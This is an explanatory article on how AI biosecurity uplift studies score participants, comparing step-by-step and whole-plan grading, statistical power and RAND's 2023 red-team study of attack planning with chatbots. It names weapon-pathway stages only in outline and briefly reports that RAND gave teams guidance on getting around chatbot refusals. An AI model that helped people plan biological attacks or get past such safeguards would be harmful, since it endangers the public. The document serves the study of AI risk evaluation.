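# Step-by-step and whole-plan scoring in tests of AI help with biological weapons

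## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study is an experiment that tests whether access to an AI system makes people better at a particular task. In biosecurity, the task is some part of what building a biological weapon would require, or a harmless exercise that calls for the same skills. Students, laboratory novices or trained biologists stand in for an attacker. AI developers use the results to decide which safeguards a new model needs, and governments use them to judge how much AI adds to the risk of an attack.

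Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from access to the AI system, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the comparison group may use, usually the internet without AI but sometimes an older or rival model. After interviewing 16 people who had run uplift studies, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the term implies an improvement, which researchers do not always find.

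Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, a US research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, whereas the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) links the term to harmful tasks that a bad actor might carry out. The same paper says that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, applies the term to gains from one model version to the next, but OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports uplift as a difference between groups of people.

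### A difference between two groups

To measure uplift, researchers give one group the internet and an AI model and another group the internet alone, score both groups' work, and subtract the internet-only group's average from the AI group's. If the averages are 6 and 5 on a ten-point scale, the uplift is one point. Some researchers divide instead. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

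A chatbot's correct and detailed answer to a question about weapons can look dangerous and still provide no uplift. If a person with a search engine would have found the same material in about the same time, the chatbot has added nothing to what that person can do. The transcript looks alarming either way, so researchers can tell whether the chatbot helped only by using a comparison group.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, some with a pre-release model and some with only a search engine. Experts rated 19% of the model's biological instruction and 69% of its chemical instruction as at least equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Yet the researchers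 confirmed material uplift over the search engine only for radiological plans, not for biological or chemical ones. To count as material, a difference had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scale's range.

Uplift is a difference, so it changes when the baseline changes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues note in their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), that search engines now build AI into their results, so people in an "internet-only" group may get AI help without asking for it, which would shrink the measured difference. If a developer instead uses its previous model as the baseline for each new one, it may find a small gain every time while the total uplift over having no AI keeps growing. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

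### How a study runs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The trial had 153 participants and followed the usual order of such studies closely enough to serve as a worked example.

Researchers begin by deciding whose performance matters. Because they cannot recruit terrorists, they recruit substitutes whose motives and circumstances differ from an attacker's. Much of the concern is about novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, but each team defines the term differently. Active Site accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Amazon's biological participants needed at least one college course in the life sciences and could not have completed a degree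 in the field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) used people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. A finding about novices in one of these trials may therefore not hold for the novices in another.

Random assignment then splits the recruits into groups, so that talent, motivation and prior knowledge differ between the groups only by chance. In Active Site's study, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

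The researchers supplied laptops to both groups. The internet group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. The AI group had the same access plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Without it, people who had never used a chatbot might have gained little from access to one. The separation held fairly well, though four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to occasional use of AI.

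The work can take hours or months. Amazon's participants had one six-hour session to write a plan, and some returned on a second day to revise it with the model. Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five laboratory tasks. They received a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it.

Grading is blind when the graders do not know which group produced the work, so their opinion of AI cannot affect the scores. Active Site's couriers collected samples under coded identities and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Amazon's facilitators deleted any remark in a written plan that revealed the model. A study cannot blind its participants this way, because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Their expectations of it may therefore account for some of the measured effect.

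Finally, the researchers compare the scores and estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance. With few participants, they can easily miss a real improvement, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state what a small experiment could and could not have shown.

### The pathway and its stages

The pathway is the sequence of work from choosing a weapon to using it. OpenAI divided it into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Ideation is choosing a weapon and a rough plan. Acquisition is getting the biological agent and whatever else the work needs. Magnification is making more of the agent, and it includes scale-up, the move from a small quantity to a large one. Formulation is turning the product into a usable form, and it includes stabilization, which keeps the product from losing its effect. Release is delivering the weapon to its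 target. Every stage contains steps, which are single pieces of work that can succeed or fail.

Other researchers divide the pathway differently, which affects what their scores can measure. Gupta and colleagues used eight headings for chemical and biological plans, gave participants the first three sections already completed and asked them to plan the rest. Their "production" heading covers both the first small batch and scale-up, and graders gave it one set of marks. If a model helped with scale-up but nothing else under that heading, the effect on the production score would be smaller than on a separate score for scale-up.

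No study follows the pathway from end to end. In the RAND interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls the existing tests "snapshots" and describes getting information out of a model as one small step in a long process. Each test also covers only the pathway its researchers chose. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues stressed that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on untested ones.

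### One grade or many

Whole-plan scoring gives one grade to a complete plan or workflow, while step scoring grades each step or stage separately. A research team can do both. Amazon's graders rated every element of a plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. For each element, they had to assume that everything before it had gone right. At the end, they estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon or cause mass casualties. Active Site likewise recorded who completed the core sequence of tasks and who completed each task.

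The choice matters because the two methods can give different results for the same work. Suppose a plan has five steps and fails unless all five are right. If people with only the internet get two steps right and people with AI get four, whole-plan scoring marks both plans as failures and shows no uplift, although the AI group would need to correct only one more step for its plan to work. Step-by-step scoring can show uplift when AI improves only a step that most people manage anyway, even though the plan still fails because nobody gets another step right.

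Whole-plan scoring can miss real help with a step if the plan still fails, while step-by-step scoring can count help that doesn't change the outcome. Both errors are logically possible, and the disagreement is about which one the actual studies make and how large it is.

### Text, answers and physical work

A grade also depends on what participants hand in. Amazon's participants handed in written plans, and the experts who graded them had to estimate whether the plans would work, because nobody may carry them out. Gupta and colleagues concede that these judgements are untested projections. A well-written plan may score highly even if its writer could never carry it out.

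Questions with known answers are easier to mark, and the trial by Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of them. In that trial, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much a person will gain from using it, which is why researchers include human participants. A correct answer also doesn't show that the person who gave it could do the work.

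Physical laboratory work is the most expensive kind of work to test and the closest to what an attacker would have to do. Romero-Severson and colleagues use the term "real uplift" only for improvement at the laboratory bench, not for uplift in knowledge. The distinction depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise by eye that a culture is unhealthy. Researchers disagree about how much protection a lack of tacit knowledge gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, think that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on this barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute part of the novices' trouble at Active Site to wrong advice from the models.

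A fourfold gain on written questions does not establish how large the gain would be in the laboratory, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues against comparing uplift figures across written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

### Who runs the studies, and what they withhold

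AI developers run many of these trials on their own models, often with outside specialists. OpenAI hired the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to write and grade its tasks, and Amazon worked with Nemesys Insights. Independent groups such as Active Site also run trials, as do RAND and the British institute. Developers and outside groups sometimes share money and expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, was one of Active Site's funders and had a seat on the trial's advisory board, but it had no authority over the trial's design.

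Published studies seldom include their tasks or rubrics (the criteria graders use to award marks), mainly because of the information hazard, the harm that could follow from spreading certain knowledge. A rubric for a weapons task lists what a correct answer contains, so publishing it would be close to publishing the answer. OpenAI withheld both its tasks and its rubrics for this reason. It also based each of its five tasks on a different agent and process, so that no participant could combine the answers to make one weapon, and it limited the number of participants because each new trial exposes more people to the material.

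Commercial confidentiality also limits what outsiders can see. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the researchers behind three of them did not expect to publish, for proprietary or security reasons. Published results can also lack detail. One interviewee complained that model cards, which are developers' public summaries of a model and its tests, often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. Outsiders who cannot see the steps cannot judge which were hard, so they cannot easily tell whether a gain on one of them matters.

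Most published human trials concern biology. Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies with human participants from 2023 to 2026, and nine are wholly or mainly biological. The other two, a 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts and a trial by Amazon, covered a mix of weapon types. None of the listed studies dealt with chemical or nuclear weapons alone. Unpublished trials of this kind may exist, since the contractor Signature Science (2026) advertises that it designs tests of chemical as well as biological laboratory uplift. Amazon's results suggest that biological findings may not apply to other weapons. With the same model and grading rules, uplift was clearest for radiological plans, and biological plans gave the least cause for concern.

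## How scoring rules can hide or reveal help on a step

How much one step matters to a whole pathway depends on how the steps combine. In the simplest model, a person must pass every step in turn, and passing one does not change the odds of passing the next. The chance of finishing the pathway is then the product of the chances at the separate steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Uplift multiplies across steps in the same way when researchers express it as a ratio, the AI group's chance of success divided by the internet group's. The product of the ratios for each step equals the same ratio for finishing all the steps. A step on which AI makes no difference has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the product.

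In an invented pathway with five steps, people with only the internet have chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 of completing each step. Multiplying these gives a chance of finishing of about 6.5%. If AI raises the chance at step four from 0.3 to 0.6 and has no other effect, the chance of finishing doubles to about 13%.

Doubling the chance of passing any step would double the chance of finishing, but only a hard step has a chance low enough to double. The chance of passing step one is already 0.9, so perfect help there would raise the chance of finishing only from 6.5% to 7.2%. Perfect help with step four, where the chance is 0.3, would raise it to 21.6%. Step four is therefore the bottleneck step, the one that most limits the chance of finishing. A scoring rule that adds up points can obscure this. Raising step one from 0.9 to 1 and raising step four from 0.3 to 0.4 each add 0.1 to the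 average number of steps passed, but the first increases the chance of finishing by a ninth and the second by a third.

### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More* (*Health Security*, 2020), Sandberg and Nelson modelled the path from an actor's intent to a biological event as a chain of N independent steps. They asked whether the many actors with few resources pose a greater danger than the small number who are well resourced. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises the chain as running from a harmful intention through a biological idea, biological data and a live organism to culturing, testing and dispersal.

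*Who Should We Fear More* assumes that actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. It also assumes that an actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near one for strong actors. Under these assumptions, the paper concludes that the most likely perpetrator of a biological attack is a powerful actor, even though such actors are rare.

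Suppose, for illustration, that a strong actor has a 95% chance of success at each step, a weak actor has a 50% chance, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. With ten steps, the strong actor succeeds 60% of the time and each weak actor 0.1% of the time, so the strong actor accounts for about six times as many successes as the hundred weak ones combined. With two steps, the chances are 90% and 25%, and the weak actors account for about 28 times as many successes as the strong one. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of necessary steps falls. An AI system that made a step unnecessary would therefore help novices more than experts.

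They also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step mainly limits actors. This is a reason to grade that step separately, if researchers know which one it is. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for novel agents able to spread widely, the hardest step by far is testing how the agent would spread outside a laboratory. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones, and he thinks AI cannot make it easier because the missing information has to come from the real environment. He reached these figures by reasoning, not measurement, and they apply only to the most catastrophic kind of agent. If he is right about that kind, help with an earlier step would still multiply the chance of finishing, but that chance would stay close to zero.

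### One large gain

Suppose researchers want to detect the help with step four of the five-step pathway. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. They also have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. With a two-sided 5% test, they will wrongly report a difference, in one direction or the other, in 5% of trials where AI has no effect. If a is the success rate in the internet group, b the rate in the AI group and m the average of the two, a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

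n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% test and the 0.842 to 80% power. For the whole pathway, a is 0.0648 and b is 0.1296, and the formula gives 327 people per group. For step four alone, a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, and the formula gives 42 per group if everyone can attempt the step. The step needs fewer people because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the groups, which is 30 percentage points on the step and 6.5 points on the whole pathway.

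With 42 people per group, about three in the internet group and five in the AI group would finish the pathway. Researchers who counted only finishers would detect the doubling about one time in six.

If participants must work through the steps in order, only 36% of them would reach step four (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). The researchers would then have to recruit about 117 people per group for 42 to attempt it, which is still far fewer than 327.

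Step scoring can also detect help that hardly matters. A trial with 100 people per group would have 80% power to detect a rise in the success rate on step one from 90% to 99%, although that would raise the chance of finishing only from 6.5% to 7.1%. If the AI instead helped with step four and doubled the chance of finishing, researchers who counted only finishers in the same trial would miss the effect about two times in three. Statistical significance is therefore a poor guide to how much the help matters.

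An all-steps endpoint counts an attempt as a success only if every required step succeeds. It measures what matters most, whether people can finish, but it discards partial progress. When nearly everyone in both groups fails, the trial yields little information about the difference between them. This is called a floor effect.

Hong and colleagues met this problem in Active Site's laboratory trial. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. For those rates, the formula above, adjusted for a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, gives 75 people per group, almost exactly the number they enrolled. Far fewer people finished than expected, and the researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and 73% power to detect a tripling.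 The trial would therefore miss a doubling nearly two times in three, so finding no significant difference was weak evidence against one.

A one-sided test checks only for improvement and needs fewer people per group, 258 instead of 327 for the whole invented pathway and 33 instead of 42 for step four. That is reasonable if the only question is whether AI adds danger. But researchers who use it cannot conclude that AI made people perform worse, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the evidence does not always show an improvement.

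These calculations also assume that the internet group has no help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours or share what they learn with people in the other group. If a tenth of the internet group got the full benefit of AI on step four, the group's success rate on that step would rise from 0.3 to 0.33, and the researchers would need 53 people per group instead of 42.

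*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which tried out a protocol with volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies. It argues that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer, and that a detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful. Such a description can show why a step went better or worse. But with a handful of participants, it cannot separate the effect of AI from chance differences between the groups, and developers do face yes-or-no decisions about whether to release a model.

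### Small gains on every step

Step scoring can also miss help that is spread thinly across several steps. Suppose the internet group has a 0.5 chance of completing each of five steps and the AI group has a 0.6 chance, which is 1.2 times as high. Under the product model, the chance of finishing all five rises from 3.1% to 7.8%, a gain of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5-fold. Detecting the change on any single step would take 388 people per group, so a smaller trial could easily find no significant difference on any step even though AI more than doubled the chance of finishing.

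Scoring whether each person completes all five steps captures how gains compound across steps, but so few people finish that the required trial is hardly smaller, at 373 people per group. Researchers need far fewer people if they count how many steps each person passes and compare the group averages. Each person then contributes five results instead of one, so 77 people per group are enough to detect a rise in the average from 2.5 steps to 3.

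The method works poorly when the help affects only one step, because the four unaffected steps dilute the gain. The table gives the number of people needed per group for both patterns of help, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. These numbers apply if everyone can attempt every step and the results of different steps are independent.

| Outcome | Help with step four only (0.3 to 0.6) | Equal help with all five steps (0.5 to 0.6 each) |
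|---|---|---|
| Finishing all five steps | 327 | 373 |
| Passing one step that AI improves | 42 | 388 |
| Average number of steps passed | 169 | 77 |

No scoring rule is best for both patterns. Before choosing one, researchers need some idea of which steps the AI will help with, which is often what they are trying to find out.

The figure of 77 is also too low. People who do well on one step tend to do well on others, so five results from one person carry less information than five results from five people. If the correlation between any two steps is 0.3, the requirement rises to about 170. Hong and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that pooled results across tasks and adjusted for each task's difficulty and each participant's skill. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

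An average also lets a high score on one step make up for a failure on another, which could not happen in a real pathway. A geometric mean, which for five steps is the fifth root of the product of the scores, avoids this because it falls to zero if any step scores zero. It rises whenever the product rises, but it makes overall gains look small. In the example with help on step four, the chance of finishing doubles, but the geometric mean of the step chances rises by only 15%, from about 0.58 to 0.66.

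Multiplying has the opposite effect and makes small gains look large. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applied the product model to OpenAI's 2024 trial. Experts in that trial had scored the accuracy of written answers out of ten, on one task for each of the five stages. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities, sampled one for each stage and multiplied them together, repeating this 10,000 times. The average chance of success was 0.005 for people with only the internet and 0.017 for people who also had the AI model, a 3.4-fold difference. If a ten means certain success, these averages correspond to typical stage scores of about 3.5 and 4.4, so a gap of less than one point at each stage was enough to more than triple the overall chance of success.

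Walsh then multiplied both results by a notional 100,000 deaths and arrived at 1,200 additional expected deaths. He presents this as a theoretical exercise, and its weakest part is the conversion from scores to probabilities. A score of four out of ten means an answer had many gaps or errors, and a plan with those gaps might never work. Walsh also notes that developing a plan is different from carrying it out. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so some or all of the gap he multiplied may be due to chance.

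### The cost of testing many steps

The more steps researchers test, the more likely they are to get at least one false alarm. If AI has no effect and they test five independent steps at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty steps it is 64%. A trial that reports help on one step out of twenty is therefore weak evidence that AI helps, unless the researchers allowed for the number of tests. Choosing the most impressive step after seeing the results creates the same problem, even if the report mentions only that step.

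The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five steps, each result must meet a 1% threshold instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The correction makes real effects harder to detect, so the study needs more people. For the large gain on step four, the number needed per group rises from 42 to 63 with five steps, or to 81 with twenty. For a gain from 0.5 to 0.6, it rises from 388 to 577 with five steps. Step scoring keeps most of its advantage when the help is large and concentrated, but becomes even less practical when the help is small and spread out.

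The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when results on different steps are correlated, as they usually are. Researchers can avoid it by naming one step in advance as the main outcome, ideally one that independent evidence identifies as the bottleneck. They can also run a single test on the average across steps and treat the results for individual steps as exploratory.

How strict the statistical threshold should be depends on which mistake is worse. In medicine, a false positive may put a useless drug on the market. For a developer screening a model for dangerous help, a missed effect may be worse, and the Bonferroni correction makes missed effects more likely. Such a developer could reasonably use a looser threshold and then repeat the trial on any step that passes it.

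### Who reaches a late step

Random assignment does not keep the two groups comparable once some participants have dropped out. If researchers compare only those who reached a late step, AI's effect on the earlier steps can distort the result.

Suppose a test compares people using the internet alone with people who also have AI, and each group has 40 skilled and 60 unskilled people. Every skilled person passes an early step. None of the unskilled people pass it with the internet alone, but half of them pass it with AI. AI makes no difference at a later step, where 80% of the skilled people and 20% of the unskilled people who attempt it succeed. In the internet group, 40 people reach the later step and 32 pass (80%). In the AI group, 70 reach it and 38 pass (54%). Comparing these rates would make AI seem to make people much worse at the later step, although it has no effect there and more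 people in the AI group finished.

The distortion arises because AI helped weaker people reach the later step. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their participants chose which tasks to attempt and could attempt some only after passing others, so the results for a single task reflect both the effect of AI and differences in who attempted it.

Counting everyone the researchers randomly assigned restores a fair comparison. In this example, 38 out of 100 people pass the later step with AI and 32 without it. That difference correctly favours AI, but it combines AI's effects on both steps. The method also needs more people. In the five-step example, comparing the share of all recruits who pass step four would take 182 people per group.

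Researchers can instead start everyone at the late step and give them the correct result of the earlier work. This isolates the effect of AI on that step and makes the figure of 42 achievable. But the trial then includes people who would never have reached that step by themselves. If AI helps them more or less than it helps the people who would have reached it, the measured gain will be wrong for the second group, which matters most.

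### Where the product model fails

In the model, success at one step is independent of success at the others, but people who are skilled at one step are usually skilled at others too. Suppose half the people in a group have a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of five steps and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at every step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a 3% chance of finishing all five. But about 30% of the group would finish, nearly all of them from the skilled half.

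If AI raises only the weaker half's chance of success, from 0.1 to 0.3 at every step, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This is the same 1.2-fold gain as before, and the product model again predicts 2.5 times as many finishers. But the actual share of finishers rises only from 29.5% to 29.6%, because someone with a 0.3 chance at each of five steps still almost never finishes. In a trial like this, researchers could find a clear improvement on all five steps while hardly any additional participants completed the pathway. They cannot multiply step averages to estimate overall uplift without knowing which participants improved.

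Allowing retries can also hide AI's help on a step. Suppose AI doubles a person's chance of success on each attempt from 0.3 to 0.6. With five independent attempts, the chance of eventual success rises from 83% to 99%, an increase of only about a fifth. The main benefit is then speed, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't measure. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, so they also recorded how long people took and how often they tried. Real attempts are rarely independent, however, because someone who misunderstands a procedure may repeat the same mistake every time.

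*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, treats the number of attempts each attacker makes and the chance of success at each step as separate quantities. This lets the modellers distinguish AI that brings in new attackers from AI that lets existing attackers try more often.

Some steps have substitutes. If one method has a 30% chance of working, another has a 50% chance, and a person can try both, the chance that at least one works is 65% (1 − 0.7 × 0.5). If AI doubles the weaker method's chance to 60%, the total rises only to 80%. A step score for that method would show a twofold uplift, but the chance of getting past that point in the pathway would rise by less than a quarter. Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion that steps must be hard to bypass reflects this problem with step scores, and Walsh cautions that a real attack may not include every step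 in the chain.

In a team, a specialist can handle a step that a novice would fail, so the novice's score on that step is a poor guide to the team's chance of success. Trials can also leave out steps. Hong and colleagues omitted acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which in the product model is equivalent to setting the chance of success at those steps to 1. The share of their participants who completed the core sequence is therefore probably higher than it would have been if nothing had been provided.

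Help with one step can also change how many people start. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses a six-parameter model to estimate the risk of attacks by lone individuals. In the scenario where AI coaches people through both laboratory and operational work, Righetti assumes that more people can do the work and that the share of science and engineering graduates who would try it in a given year doubles. A trial cannot measure that second effect, because the researchers decide who takes part. Righetti also gives people with different levels of training different chances of success, which avoids some of the error of multiplying averages across a mixed population.

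Multiplying estimates for each step gives a reliable result only if each test closely matches the step it represents. In the discussion under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the modellers report that some experts thought their test task had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate. One commenter guessed that it would be better to ask experts directly about the final outcome than to combine estimates for each step. A direct estimate avoids compounding the errors made at each step, but it doesn't show which step the expert expected AI to make easier.

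## Red-team studies that grade a complete plan

In a red-team study, people play the part of an attacker so that researchers can see how far a real one might get. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the clearest example of whole-plan scoring, a study of two chatbots that RAND began in the summer of 2023. Teams with a chatbot and the internet wrote plans no better than those of teams with the internet alone. Developers have long since replaced those models, so we can learn little about current AI from the result. The scoring method is still worth examining, because RAND published enough numbers for readers to see what a single grade can hide.

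### How the teams worked

The main comparison involved 12 teams of three people, mostly researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The participants were not novices, but some knew little about past attempted biological attacks.

RAND wrote four scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Each scenario set out the attackers' aim, location, target population and resources, and the teams had to work out the rest. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. RAND randomly assigned each team's scenario and type of access.

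Each team had seven weeks to produce a written plan for the whole operation. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task, so a plan could represent up to 240 hours of work.

Eight experts judged the plans. Four biology specialists rated biological feasibility, and four security specialists rated operational feasibility, which covers the non-scientific side of an attack. Both groups used a 9-point scale, on which 1 to 3 meant a plan was untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory.

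The judges followed a Delphi procedure, in which experts compare their reasons before settling on a score. Each judge first scored the plans alone. At a two-day meeting, the judge who had scored a plan lowest explained why, followed by the judge who had scored it highest, and the others added anything those two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score. The discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, which was more than the difference RAND found between teams with and without a chatbot.

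### The viability score

RAND combined the two ratings into one viability score by taking their geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The geometric mean penalises uneven scores. A plan that scores 3 on both criteria has the same ordinary average as one that scores 5 and 1, but their geometric means are 3.0 and 2.2. RAND regards the balanced plan as more worrying.

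Mouton and colleagues give three reasons for considering biology and operations together. First, an attack needs both to succeed, so a combined score is closer to the actual risk. Second, a combined score keeps a team that concentrates on one and neglects the other from skewing the results. Third, and perhaps most important in their view, an operation can look feasible only because its planners have assumed something false about the biology. They compare this with Theranos, whose plan to deploy its blood tests widely depended on technology that didn't work.

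These are good reasons to report a combined score, but not to report it alone. RAND also published the separate ratings, so readers can see where they differ from the combined score.

The viability score also understates the effect of a critical failure, an error that would by itself make the plan fail. Because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0, a plan with completely unworkable biology and flawless operations would score √(1 × 9) = 3, the same as a plan that scores 3 on both, even though no amount of operational skill could make the first plan work. However, a graded scale preserves partial progress. If RAND had counted only satisfactory plans, every group would have scored zero, a floor effect.

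### What the scores showed

The eight teams with a chatbot had an average viability score of 3.30, against 3.52 for the four internet-only teams. If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.22 points about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with model A averaged 3.64 and teams with model B averaged 2.96, and neither average was significantly different from that of the internet-only teams.

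The separate ratings moved in opposite directions. Across both models, biological feasibility was 0.75 points lower with a chatbot and operational feasibility was 0.31 points higher. The contrast was sharpest for model A:

| Scenario | Biological, internet | Biological, model A | Operational, internet | Operational, model A | Viability, internet | Viability, model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
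| 1 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.21 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 5.50 | 3.25 | 4.75 | 4.32 | 5.11 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 3.57 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 2.99 | 4.22 |
| Average | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.06 | 3.94 | 3.52 | 3.64 |

The teams with model A scored the same as the internet team on operational feasibility in scenario 1 and higher in the other three scenarios. Their average lead was 0.88 points on operational feasibility but only 0.12 on viability.

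Scenario 3 is the clearest case of an overall score hiding a gain in one component. The team with model A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was √(1.25 × 4.50) = 2.37. The internet team scored 4.25 and 3.00, so its viability was √(4.25 × 3.00) = 3.57. The model A team's operational score was 50% higher, but its low biology score left its overall viability about a third lower.

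With a biology score of 1.25, even a perfect operations score of 9 would have given a viability score of 3.35, still below the internet team's. An ordinary average would also have put the internet team ahead, by 3.63 to 2.88, but under that method an operations score above 6 would have reversed the order.

The judges found the biology in the scenario 3 plan vague, confusing or wrong, and the team had built its operation on those errors. The higher operational rating was therefore for an operation that could not have worked as planned, and it is not evidence that the chatbot gave real operational help that the viability score concealed. RAND's defence of joint scoring fits this case well.

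The comparison also cannot show what caused the difference in scores. Only one team worked on each scenario with each type of access, and the two teams in any comparison differed in skill, interests and approach as well as in access to a chatbot. Random assignment evens out such differences only when each group has many teams.

The pattern across scenarios adds only a little evidence. If model A had no effect, its teams would still win all three untied operational comparisons one time in eight. RAND also tested two models on two criteria, which gave it four chances to find an advantage. Only model A's average operational score exceeded the internet teams', and the p-value for that difference was 0.14. It was unclear from the chat logs whether the better operational ideas had come from the model.

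Even so, combining the scores makes help with one part harder to detect. If a chatbot really raised the average operational score from 3.06 to 3.94 and left biology at 4.13, viability would rise by only about 0.48 points, roughly half the operational gain.

Help with a single biological stage would affect the overall score even less, because RAND's biological rating covers acquisition, magnification and formulation together. If a judge gave equal weight to four parts of the biological work and a chatbot improved one of them by two points, the biological rating would rise by half a point and the viability score by about 0.2. A judge who based the rating on the plan's worst flaw might not change it at all. Mouton and colleagues point out that two plans can both score 4.00 for biology for very different reasons, and they suggest dividing the criteria more finely in future studies.

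Walsh (2024) makes a similar criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. None of the plans seemed likely to succeed, but they may have failed in different places, and he argues that systematically comparing their contents could help in choosing countermeasures. A failed plan that needs one correction calls for a different response from one that needs ten.

### Other explanations for the null result

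RAND concluded that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack, but its evidence does not rule out other explanations.

In the RAND study, the chatbots withheld help they could have given. Model A refused many detailed questions, particularly about biology, and most of its teams went back to ordinary searching. RAND had given the teams guidance on getting around refusals, but several still struggled. The study therefore tested the models with their safeguards in place. It did not test models without safeguards or models retrained for the purpose, so it cannot show how much the same systems would have helped if they had answered freely.

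Refusals are a weaker explanation for model B's results, because it was more willing to discuss an attack. But it gave its answers in small pieces, some of which may have been wrong, and checking them took time. RAND cites research on consultants who became 19% less likely to reach a correct answer when they used a language model for a task beyond its abilities, so a chatbot that answers freely can also make work worse. The teams' own impressions did not reliably indicate how good their plans were. The model B team in scenario 1 reported that it had obtained the information it needed, but its plan received the lowest viability score of the 12.

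Differences between teams may also have swamped any effect of the chatbots. RAND added three teams to scenario 3 that show how large these differences could be. Two of them, the "crimson" teams, had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One used model A and scored 2.12, and the other used model B and scored 1.25, the lowest of all 15 teams. (The separate ratings that RAND gives for the second team, 3.00 and 1.25, would make its viability 1.94, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The team comes last either way.)

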